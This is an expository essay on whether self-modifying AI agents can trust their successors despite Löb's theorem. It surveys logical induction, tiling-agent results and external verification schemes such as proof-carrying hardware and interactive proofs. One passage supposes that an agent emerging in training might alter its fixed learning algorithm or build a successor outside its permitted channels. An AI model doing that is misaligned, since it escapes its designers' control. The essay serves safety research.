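Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* drops positive introspection, the principle that an agent believes that it believes whatever it believes. This is one of the three conditions under which Löb's theorem holds for belief. The paper presents two logics without it. In both, whatever an agent knows is true, the agent believes whatever it knows, and its beliefs are consistent. One logic adds that an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The other adds the weaker condition that an agent believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ.

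Ahrenbach gives a model in which Löb's theorem fails for belief, so the logic doesn't imply the theorem. But he insists that a logic for humanlike agents must include self-referential sentences, and for knowledge this leads to a contradiction even without introspection. The contradiction comes from a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬KL, where Kφ means "the agent knows φ".

1. KL → L, because knowledge is true.
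2. L → ¬KL, by the choice of L.
3. So ¬KL, and therefore L.
4. L is now a theorem, and by the rules of the logic the agent knows every theorem. So KL, which contradicts line 3.

Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. It doesn't apply to belief alone, because the logic has no axiom that beliefs are true. For the same reason, an agent can't infer that an action is good from the fact that its successor will believe it is. The logics therefore don't help the agent approve an equally strong successor, and Ahrenbach doesn't claim to have proved that they do. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T also can't drop introspection, because T proves □φ → □□φ.

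### Comparing the new version with the old

An agent can also replace its reasoning system without judging whether the system is sound. Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, accepts a new version of its own proof checker if it receives a proof that

□[new]φ → □[old]φ, for every φ.

The new checker may accept much shorter proofs, but it must not prove anything that the old one couldn't. This condition doesn't involve the reflection principle, because it concerns only what each checker can prove, not what is true. Milawa can therefore accept a successor that is equally strong, but not one that is stronger. Someone who accepts that the original logic is sound can show by induction that every later version proves only truths. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis proved Milawa sound down to the machine code that runs it. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to extend HOL in a similar way,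 but they wanted to require a proof that the new version is sound. This would also allow the new version to be stronger.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies a related condition to programming languages that can modify their own interpreter, the program that determines what expressions mean. A language model, a person or a search procedure may propose a change, and a small trusted checker accepts it only with a valid proof. In her example, the change must preserve whatever already worked. The checker accepts a change that makes the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) evaluate to 24 by multiplication. It rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because 1 + 2 would no longer be 3.

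The criteria for admitting changes can also change, but only if a checker one level up accepts the change. No checker accepts changes to its own criteria, so the levels resemble the descending theories. Amin argues that such systems have become practical because proof checkers now work at scale and language models can write many of the proofs. She lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

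## Replacing proof with probabilities for mathematical statements

The constructions in the previous section all require an agent to prove something about its successor before building it. An agent could instead act when the statement it would otherwise have to prove is highly probable. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, nobody can prove its consistency within Peano arithmetic, yet mathematicians rely on that consistency with great confidence and seem justified in doing so.

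In the tank example, A₁ couldn't prove in T that its successor A₀ was safe, because the proof would have shown that T is consistent. Suppose A₁ gives T's consistency a probability of 99.99 per cent. If A₀ is worth 1 unit when it works and a flood costs 1,000 units, building A₀ has an expected value of about

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 0.9,

so A₁ builds it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

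Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply the figure of 99.99 per cent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of being unsure what a known program will output. We may not know its input, or we may know the input but not have worked out the result. The second kind is logical uncertainty, which thinking can remove without any new observation. Most people are uncertain in this way about whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. But the usual rules of probability require P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who obeys the rules must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

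### Probabilities for statements about probabilities

An agent that judges its own reasoning also needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result on this by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and described it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no formula of a language picks out its true sentences. They add a symbol P to the language of T, so that sentences can mention the probability of other sentences. P has to give every theorem of T probability 1 and obey the usual rules, so it has no logical uncertainty about what T proves. It also has to satisfy the probabilistic reflection principle, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

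if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent with these probabilities knows each of them to any number of decimal places, but may not know any of them exactly. The small error is what defeats the liar paradox. Take a number p between 0 and 1, say 0.8, and use the diagonal construction to obtain a sentence G with

T ⊢ G ↔ P(G) < p.

Suppose the agent knew its probabilities exactly. If P(G) were below p, the agent would be certain of that and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were p or more, the agent would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Every value leads to a contradiction.

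Under the reflection principle, the same reasoning rules out every value of P(G) except p. If P(G) = 0.8, the agent is certain that P(G) lies between 0.79 and 0.81, and between 0.7999 and 0.8001, but each of these intervals contains numbers on both sides of 0.8. The agent can therefore give probability 0.8 to "P(G) is below 0.8" without contradicting itself. A small drawback is that the agent gives a false sentence a probability of 80 per cent, since P(G) is exactly 0.8 and G is therefore false.

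Löb's theorem also fails for these probabilities. Replace "T proves φ" with "P(φ) is above one half", and take the contradiction ⊥ as φ. Since P(⊥) = 0, the reflection principle makes the agent certain that P(⊥) is below one half. It is therefore certain of the sentence

P(⊥) > ½ → ⊥,

which corresponds to □⊥ → ⊥. If Löb's theorem carried over, the agent would have to be certain of ⊥, but it gives ⊥ probability 0. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because the sentence is about P and not about proofs in T. The reflection principle leaves open what probability the agent gives to ¬□⊥.

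The proof of Löb's theorem fails when high probability replaces provability, because high probabilities don't combine as proofs do. If T proves φ → ψ and φ, it proves ψ. But if an agent gives each of φ → ψ and φ a probability of 0.9, the probability of ψ may be only 0.8.

*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem for "truth-teller" sentences, such as a sentence H equivalent to P(H) > p. By Löb's theorem, a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. The reflection principle only narrows P(H) to 0, p or 1, because the agent is certain of H if P(H) is above p and certain that H is false if P(H) is below p. This argument does not determine which of the three values P(H) takes.

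Christiano and his co-authors prove that a suitable P exists, but their proof doesn't provide a way to compute it. For any candidate function Q, they consider all the functions that assign probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that is true when P stands for Q. At least one such function always exists, because a function can assign probability 1 to everything that is true on that reading. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some Q belongs to its own collection, and this Q satisfies the reflection principle. The theorem needs a form of continuity, which the strict inequalities supply because a true strict inequality stays true under a small enough change in Q.

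No algorithm could compute such a P, even roughly, because a program can again do the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The program runs the algorithm to get the probability that the program itself will output 1, then outputs 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. T can prove what the program outputs, so the correct probability is 0 or 1, and the algorithm's answer is wrong by at least one half. As mentioned in the previous section, Fallenstein and Soares report that an approach based on probabilities also leads to endless postponement, which is a further reason for caution.

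### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the probabilities change from day to day. A program that contradicts the prediction about it can make one day's estimate wrong, but later estimates can be correct.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of a share on day n. A slow process lists the theorems of the theory T, and Dₙ is the finite set it has listed by day n. A trader is a program that on day n writes down a rule for buying and selling shares, given the prices up to that day. It must write the rule in time polynomial in n, and the rule must be continuous, so that a slight change in prices changes the trades only slightly.

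Garrabrant and colleagues use plausible worlds to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its cash and shares, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The **logical induction criterion** requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

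For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day can lose only what it spends before the sentence appears in Dₙ. From then on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader makes 50 cents a day and exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that T never settles. Suppose T proves φ ∨ ψ but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The trader has paid $5, and once φ ∨ ψ is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only when someone proved a sentence would give the probability that the sentence is provable. Valuing shares by plausible worlds instead lets unprovable sentences have positive probabilities and makes the probabilities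 of φ and ¬φ add up to 1.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* combines all the traders into one and then sets prices that this combined trader cannot beat.

It can list the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that exceeds its limit. For each trader k and each whole number b, it makes a version of the trader that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars. It then adds all these versions together, giving each the weight 2^(−k−b). The total possible loss is

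Σ 2^(−k−b) · b = 2 dollars.

If any single trader could make unlimited profits with limited losses, so could the combined trader, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader.

Setting the prices seems circular, since the trader's orders depend on them. The algorithm uses continuity to get around this. Imagine adjusting a list of prices by raising the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, within the limits of 0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one close enough to limit the day's profit to 2^(−n) dollars:

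```
on day n:
    combine the first n traders, with their budgets and weights
    search for prices at which the combined trader
        gains at most 2^(-n) dollars in every world
    publish these prices
```

Over all days, the combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so neither it nor any trader it contains exploits the market.

This is a proved guarantee about a program that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The program's self-reference doesn't put it beyond proof, contrary to what the critics' argument suggests. However, the guarantee covers only the program's probabilities, not whether it causes harm.

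### Confidence in the theory

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the other properties of a logical inductor by describing a trader that would exploit any market that lacked them. If a price moved up and down forever by some fixed amount, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price converges. If a theorem's price converged to less than 1, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying shares in the theorem, so the limit is 1.

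Prices can also reach the right level long before a proof appears. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that a program can write down quickly, however hard they are to prove. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. Otherwise, the price of φₙ on day n would be below $1 by at least some fixed margin infinitely often. A trader could buy one share, wait until φₙ is proved in T, collect the profit and repeat. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but T has no general proof of this. For each n, running the program on n gives a proof in T that the output is 0, 1 or 2. The logical inductor eventually gives these statements high probabilities without waiting for the runs to finish.

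Statements about consistency are of this kind, since a consistent T proves each Con(k), the statement that it has no proof of a contradiction within k characters. So for every computable function f,

Pₙ(Con(f(n))) → 1.

If f(n) is 2^(2^n), the statement for day 10 covers proofs of up to about 10^308 characters. Friedman's lower bound, described earlier, implies that proofs of such statements are extremely long. The algorithm can assign the statements a high probability without finding their proofs.

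This helps A₁. Suppose A₀ searches only proofs of up to f(n) characters and receives the request for 70 litres, which would overfill the tank. As n grows, a logical inductor's probability that A₀ will find a faulty proof and add the water approaches 0. The same holds if A₀ uses a theory stronger than T, provided that theory is consistent too.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these results are unimpressive on their own. An algorithm that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would satisfy them too. But if a program can quickly list inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1, even when the shortest contradiction is very long.

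The probability of the general statement that T is consistent, ∀k Con(k), instead converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, though that number isn't guaranteed to be high. The probability can't approach 0 because a trader could then exploit the market. The trader would buy one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price approached 0, the trader would collect more and more shares, and because T never refutes the statement, on every day there would be a plausible world in which all of them pay. The same argument, applied to the negation, shows that the price can't approach 1.

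### Confidence in later beliefs

An agent that builds a successor, or simply keeps thinking, has to decide how far to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached. Let f(n) be a later day than n, let φₙ count as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n. To express "the later probability is above p", Garrabrant and colleagues use a soft threshold Iₙ. It is 0 if P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δₙ for a small δₙ, and in between it rises in a straight line. Their self-trust theorem is

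Eₙ(φₙ · Iₙ) ≳ p · Eₙ(Iₙ),

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to nothing as n grows.

Take p = 0.95, and suppose that today the algorithm gives a 20 per cent chance that it will later assign φ a probability above 95 per cent. Ignoring the narrow zone where the threshold is soft, the theorem requires the probability that this happens and φ is true to be at least about

0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.

That leaves at most about a 1 per cent chance that it will become that confident and be wrong. If it learned today that it would later be more than 95 per cent sure of φ, it would immediately give φ a probability of about 95 per cent or more, even if φ had seemed unlikely before. It doesn't need to know which arguments will persuade it.

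This resembles the reflection principle that A₁ lacked, with "I will be confident of φ" in place of "T proves φ". The soft threshold prevents a paradox. Let φₙ be the sentence "the probability of φₙ on day f(n) is below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, φₙ is false, so an agent told this value should give φₙ a probability of almost 0. If the agent is told only that the later value is extremely close to 0.5, it should give φₙ a probability of about 0.5. A rule that always deferred to exact later values would therefore be wrong. For a series of liar sentences, each equivalent to "my probability on day n is below 0.8", the probability on day n approaches 0.8, as in the system of Christiano and his co-authors.

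Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't rule this out, because they restrict what T proves, and a sentence can have a high price without T proving it. T still doesn't prove ¬□⊥, or □φ → φ for any φ that it doesn't already prove. Garrabrant and colleagues also assume that T is consistent when they derive these properties. If T were inconsistent, then from some day on no world would be plausible, and the criterion would allow any prices. Carrying out their argument in T would therefore show only that, if T is consistent, the algorithm can trust itself.

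### What a high probability leaves out

The theorems describe the prices as n grows without limit. They don't give a day after which the prices are reliable, and for theorems of T in general no algorithm can compute one. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for each sentence φ and each margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then decide whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches at once. One search looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the one computed for ε, on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. If φ isn't a theorem, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of T.

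The criterion constrains prices only in the long run, which is a serious weakness for a safety argument. It would still hold if someone replaced the prices for the first billion days with arbitrary numbers, so an agent that sees a price of 0.99 today can't infer from the criterion alone that the price is reliable. The track record of people or programs that have made many similar predictions may give it better evidence, but that evidence doesn't come from the self-trust theorem.

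The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To check a list of prices, it has to consider possible combinations of truth values for the sentences being traded, and each added sentence can double the number of combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm doesn't choose actions or which questions to think about, so it is only one part of an agent.

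Even an ideal probability would not make a program provably safe. Pₙ(Safe(e)) = 0.99 is compatible with T proving that e is safe, proving that it is unsafe, or proving neither. For example, the earlier program opens a safe if it finds a contradiction in T. A consistent T can't prove that the program never opens the safe, so a logical inductor's probability that it never does converges to something below 1, perhaps well below. The inductor's probability on day n that the safe stays shut for the next f(n) steps still approaches 1.

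For most purposes the statement about f(n) steps is enough, because nobody needs a guarantee that covers infinite time. But if an agent relies on a separate probability for each of many rewrites, the risks can accumulate again, unless they all come from the same doubt about T.

This approach therefore answers a different objection from the one the critics raise. Under this approach, an agent that cannot prove its own reasoning sound may still have good grounds for relying on it, but this will not satisfy anyone who insists on proof in T.

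### From trusting beliefs to building agents

A tiling agent also has to make decisions it will continue to endorse. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, posted in August 2018, describes a difficulty for an agent that wants to perform the "hamster dance" but can't work out the next movement. The agent could compare moving its left arm with moving its right, but neither option is the same as "do whatever the dance requires next". If a ready-made policy can perform the dance, the agent has a reason to hand control to it and stop choosing its own actions. If the agent could compute the policy's next movement, it could copy that movement and remain the kind of agent it is.

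The post's argument also assumes that the agent trusts its future expectations under certain conditions. The post describes this assumption as false in general but plausible in a special case, and leaves open whether logical inductors satisfy it even in that case.

Abram Demski returned to tiling in a series of projects. The forum index *Tiling agents* lists his announcement that he was leaving MIRI in August 2024, a call for collaborators that November and a lecture series on tiling agents in January 2025. In March 2025 he, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published what they describe as mathematical sketches. In these sketches, one version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that other version, and a set of properties tiles if earlier versions trust later ones to keep those properties. The agents maximise expected utility and don't have to prove that each action is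 good.

Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. Their example is a game with a reliable predictor and a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $100 provided the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

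½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars.

After heads, an ordinary agent refuses to pay because it sees only a loss of $10. Before the toss, it would like to change its later self, so its way of deciding does not tile. An updateless agent pays, so it has no need to change its later self.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They assume fairness, meaning that utility depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. An environment that gave agents lower utility for being written in C++ would be unfair. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. The two policies have the same utility under fairness, so the agent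 gains nothing by modifying itself.

They don't find this result very satisfying. The agent has settled everything in advance, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict. It is also unrealistic to expect a powerful agent to work out its response to every possible observation at once.

Another version of the theory chooses each action separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button twice, without knowing at either press what it does at the other. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. So it presses red, even though two greens would pay more and it would change its other choice to green if it could.

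Demski and colleagues rule out such cases with a coordination assumption. Roughly, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when judged separately. Combined with fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its decisions are good, which is what a theory of self-trust should explain.

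They therefore replace it with more detailed conditions. One, "Faith in Joint Argmax", concerns an agent that makes one choice now and leaves another to a later calculation. The agent must expect to do at least as well by leaving the later choice to that calculation as by fixing any particular action now. An agent that knows everything that follows from its definitions knows what the calculation will output, but a logically uncertain agent may not, and it may doubt that the result will be good.

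*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses this gap. It describes the theorem by Demski and colleagues as requiring coherent probabilities and logical omniscience, which logical induction was meant to relax. Its abstract claims that the condition can be weakened to allow an error if the average error goes to zero as the agent learns, and that every use of omniscience in the theorem can be reduced to a single condition on the logical inductor. If these claims are right, they connect the two lines of work, but a guarantee about long-run averages still allows individual bad decisions.

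None of these tiling results shows that an agent is safe. An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may still do so if it is indifferent. Harmful goals can tile as well as harmless ones. The fairness assumption can fail in practice, for example if other agents read the agent's code and treat it differently because of how it reasons. Demski and colleagues expect that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they yield significant practical advice.

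### Keeping the learning rule fixed

Some researchers doubt that an agent needs to approve changes to every part of itself. A designer could keep the learning algorithm (sometimes called the meta-level) fixed and let only what it learns change, and the system might still become very capable. Since the algorithm would never be replaced, nobody would have to show that it would approve its replacement. This could let research on such systems avoid much of the difficulty of full self-improvement.

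Supporters of tiling research reply that a learning algorithm designed to be fixed may not stay fixed. Training might produce an agent inside the system with its own goals, and that agent might try to change the algorithm or build a successor outside the system. Results about the algorithm's eventual behavior are of limited use if it takes longer to converge than the system will run.

This reply shows that someone has to justify the claim that the meta-level stays fixed, but not that the system must trust its own reasoning. The self-trust problem doesn't arise for the fixed part if the learned part can't alter the learning algorithm or act outside its permitted channels. If the learned part can do either, fixing the algorithm in the design achieves little. So whether a fixed meta-level makes tiling unnecessary depends on how well designers can control the system's actions and how much capability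 they lose by doing so.

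## Proofs checked by something other than the agent

The tiling agents of the preceding sections had to approve their successors in the theory they already used. A person checking whether an agent is safe can instead reason in any theory she has grounds to trust, and she can choose which facts about the agent to prove. The critics' second premise, that a safety proof must show that reasoning as strong as its own can be trusted, leaves out both possibilities.

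### A stronger theory outside the agent

Suppose an agent M performs an action a only after finding a proof in T of H(a), "a is harmless". Let T⁺ be T together with the reflection principle for T, in a form that allows variables:

∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), for every formula φ.

Here □ still means provability in T, not in T⁺. A verifier who reasons in T⁺ can complete the argument that A₁ could not complete in T. From M's program, the verifier can show that T proves H(a) for every action a that M performs, and H(a) then follows by the new axiom. So T⁺ proves that M does no harm. For some agents of this kind, such as the successor A₀ that searched for proofs before filling the tank, T cannot prove this.

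The step from T to T⁺ is the same as one step in the descending series of theories. But the verifier isn't one of the agents in the series, so she doesn't run out of theories. Suppose M may install a new version only with a proof in T that the new version follows M's own rule for both acting and installing further versions. T⁺ can then prove by induction that every version follows the rule, because the reflection principle lets T⁺ conclude at each replacement that what T proved about the new version is true. One proof in T⁺ therefore covers an unlimited line of successors that all reason in T.

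The verifier often needs less than the full reflection principle. If every possible harm would show up in a finite run, as with the tank, she only has to add the assumption that T is consistent. For a requirement such as "the program eventually answers every request", she needs the reflection principle for statements about halting.

The verifier, rather than the agent, now has to assume that T is sound, or at least consistent, and neither T nor T⁺ can prove its own consistency. If an axiom of T is false, M may do harm despite the proof in T⁺. How much more the verifier has to assume depends on T. If T is Peano arithmetic, a mathematician who accepts ordinary set theory assumes nothing new, because set theory proves the reflection principle for Peano arithmetic by showing that the axioms are true of the whole numbers and that the rules preserve truth. If the agent itself reasons in set theory,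 the verifier needs stronger assumptions, such as the large cardinals that Fallenstein and Kumar used, and fewer people will accept them.

This is enough to refute the general claim that no program could be provably safe. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, notes that Gödel's theorem gives unprovable statements for each axiom system, but no statement that every axiom system fails to prove. The critics are still right that no consistent theory proves the safety of every safe agent, and in particular that each theory will miss some agents that rely on that same theory, but that doesn't mean no agent can be proved safe.

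### Proving something about the outputs

A verifier can also leave the agent's reasoning out of the safety proof. The wrapper described earlier did this for rules that a program can check directly, and a proof checker extends the method to rules that are harder to check. The agent submits an action and a proof in T that the action is harmless, and the checker allows the action only if every line of the proof is valid.

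It doesn't matter where the proof came from. A neural network may have guessed it, or an agent that reasons in a much stronger theory may have found it and translated it into T. Either way, the checker has established a theorem about one action, and that theorem contains no reference to the agent.

Self-reference arises again in two places. The first is the general statement that every action the checker approves is harmless, which is the reflection principle for H. T can't prove this, but the operators can prove it in T⁺ or simply rely on each theorem individually. The second is building a successor that will act on its own proofs. The agent then needs a proof in T that the successor is harmless, and runs into the Löbian obstacle. The designers don't need that proof if the successor's actions have to pass the same checker, because the successor can then do no more than the agent could.

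### Machines that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building such checkers into the machines that an AI could use to do damage. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would add hardware that refuses to run any program without a valid proof.

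They apply this to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software would output only designs with a safety proof, the chips in the data centre would run only certified programs, the DNA synthesiser would require a proof before making a sequence, and the drones would require one before taking off. The group would have to get past all of these checks.

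People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. AI would write the code and the proofs, "but not the proof-checker". Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead discover useful algorithms during training, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code.

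The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes time proportional to the length of the proof. AI can shorten the search by splitting a theorem into parts, though a suitable place to split it still has to be found. In Tegmark and Omohundro's simplified count, finding a proof of length 2n means searching 2^(2n) candidates, while finding two separate proofs of length n means searching 2^n + 2^n. With n = 20, the split reduces about a trillion candidates to about two million.

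Most of these proofs involve no self-reference. To show that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list, the verifier analyses a comparison between strings. The difficulty can arise with meta-contracts, Tegmark and Omohundro's term for rules for changing other rules. If a meta-contract requires a vote, the verifier only has to show that the machine counts the votes correctly. If the meta-contract admits any new rule that T proves safe, she needs T⁺ to show that all the admitted rules are safe. The same holds for an AI whose deployed code acts on proofs it finds itself.

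Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system without a safety proof is dangerous. By Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems, a statement that holds in every model of a theory can be proved in that theory. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that, since computers have finitely many states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a powerful AI may find it.

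The lack of a safety proof doesn't, in general, mean that a program has a flaw an attacker could exploit. If T is consistent, it can't prove the safety of the program that opens a safe if it finds a contradiction in T. By the completeness theorem, there is then a model of T in which the safe opens, but only after a nonstandard number of steps, larger than every ordinary number, so no attacker can wait long enough. For a machine with a fixed finite memory and known behaviour, the lack of any proof would imply a flaw, because one could in principle check every state. But there are usually far too many states to check, so a proof may exist that nobody could ever write down, and the lack of a known proof doesn't show that there is a flaw.

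### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A proof about code doesn't by itself cover what the code does to its surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
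- a verifier, which supplies a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

The tank shows why the first component matters. Suppose that in the world model, up to 2 litres more may flow in after the controller orders the inlet valve to shut. The original controller accepts any request that brings the level to at most 100 litres, so in this model the level can reach 102 and the proof fails. The proof succeeds for a controller that measures the level before each request and accepts r litres only if level + r + 2 ≤ 100. If the real valve leaks 5 litres, that proof is still correct, but the tank may overflow.

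A world model doesn't have to predict everything. Where human behaviour is too complex, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. The guarantee can also be a bound on probability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, and the AI provably meets the specification in the model, they put the probability that it meets the specification in reality at

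(1 − ε)^n or more.

This bound falls as n grows, as does the chance of surviving many risky rewrites. They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, having a backup controller ready to take over, and limiting how long each approval lasts.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof that people can read. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. At level 8 the verifier tests the system and can bound how much it has not yet covered, and at level 9 it establishes a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

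The guarantee can hold even if nobody understands how the AI works, because the verifier can check the output alone. As with proof-carrying code, self-reference arises only for some outputs. The verifier can check a plan for balancing an electricity grid against a model of the grid, but if the output is a new agent that will act on its own proofs, the world model has to cover what that agent will do. The verifier can either reason in a stronger theory than the agent's or use a model that assumes the agent could take any action its equipment permits. The second option avoids having to analyze the agent's reasoning, but it may rule out useful agents.

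### A weak verifier and a strong prover

A written proof may be too long to check, or the property may have no short proof. Carlson proposes using interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power and catches false claims with high probability.

In a textbook example that Carlson uses, a prover tries to convince a colour-blind verifier that two wallets, one red and one green, differ in colour. The verifier hides the wallets behind her back, switches them or not at random, and asks which is which. A prover who sees the difference always answers correctly, while one who doesn't has to guess and gets through k rounds with probability 2^(−k), which for 100 rounds is less than one in 10^30. After enough correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the wallets differ in colour, even though she can't see the difference herself.

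The same idea works for hard calculations. Suppose a prover claims that exactly N assignments of "true" and "false" satisfy a long formula. The verifier asks how many of these make the first variable true and how many make it false. The two answers must add up to N, so if N is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. She picks one of the two cases at random and repeats the question for the next variable, until every variable has a value and she can check the last answer herself. If she chose only between "true" and "false", a false claim would usually go undetected. The actual protocol therefore turns the formula into a polynomial and picks values from a large range of numbers, which makes a false claim very likely to be caught.

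Self-reference doesn't arise here because the error bound holds for every possible prover, whatever theory it reasons in and whatever it believes about itself. The bound has an ordinary mathematical proof, and the verifier doesn't need the reflection principle for the prover's theory. Of the three proposals, this one conflicts most directly with the second premise, because the reasoning behind the claim may be far stronger than anything the verifier can do.

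The weakness lies in the link to safety. Carlson lists what the method requires, including a property to test, a protocol suited to it and a mathematical representation of the property. Carlson's own examples show how hard the last is. In one of them, each node in a robot's decision tree has a prime number, and a path through the tree corresponds to the product of its primes. The path to the node "Is task ethical?", which has the number 31, gives

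2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558.

Anyone can confirm that 31 divides 558, and therefore that the path includes the ethical test. But this doesn't show that the test gives the right answer, or that the robot obeys it.

Carlson also proposes testing randomly chosen behaviours. The tiny error probability then applies to each claim the verifier checks, not to the behaviours she does not test. If one behaviour in a million is dangerous, 1,000 random tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it.

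Another of Carlson's examples has a more solid mathematical basis. To detect tampering, the verifier compares an AI's control program with a stored reference copy. The method applies to programs made up of yes-or-no questions, where no question appears more than once on any path. Such a program with m questions can be turned into a polynomial in m variables. If two programs behave differently, and each variable can take at least 3m values, their polynomials agree at a random point with probability at most one third. After 20 independent comparisons, the probability of missing a difference is below one in a billion. In Carlson's version the prover evaluates the polynomials, so a dishonest prover could report equal values, but the verifier can easily evaluate them herself. The test shows that the program is unchanged, so the program is safe only if the reference copy was.

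### Who verifies the verifier?

All three proposals rely on a checker, which can have faults. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that we can't trust a proof more than we trust whatever checked it. A second verifier could check the first, but it would need checking too, and so on without end. A verifier that checks itself doesn't help, because an error might make it report that it is correct, and Gödel's theorem limits what it can prove about itself. Yampolskiy concludes that more effort can raise our confidence but never bring it to 100 per cent, and that AI is therefore unverifiable.

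Like Gumbau Mezquita's regress of supervisors, this argument is strongest when each verifier is as complicated as the thing it verifies, but proof checkers are simpler than what they verify. Tegmark and Omohundro say the Metamath checker is 300 lines of Python, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people would have to understand only the checker, not the AI or the proof. Several teams can write checkers independently and run all of them on the same proof. If two checkers each have a one in a thousand chance of missing a particular fault, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is one in a million.

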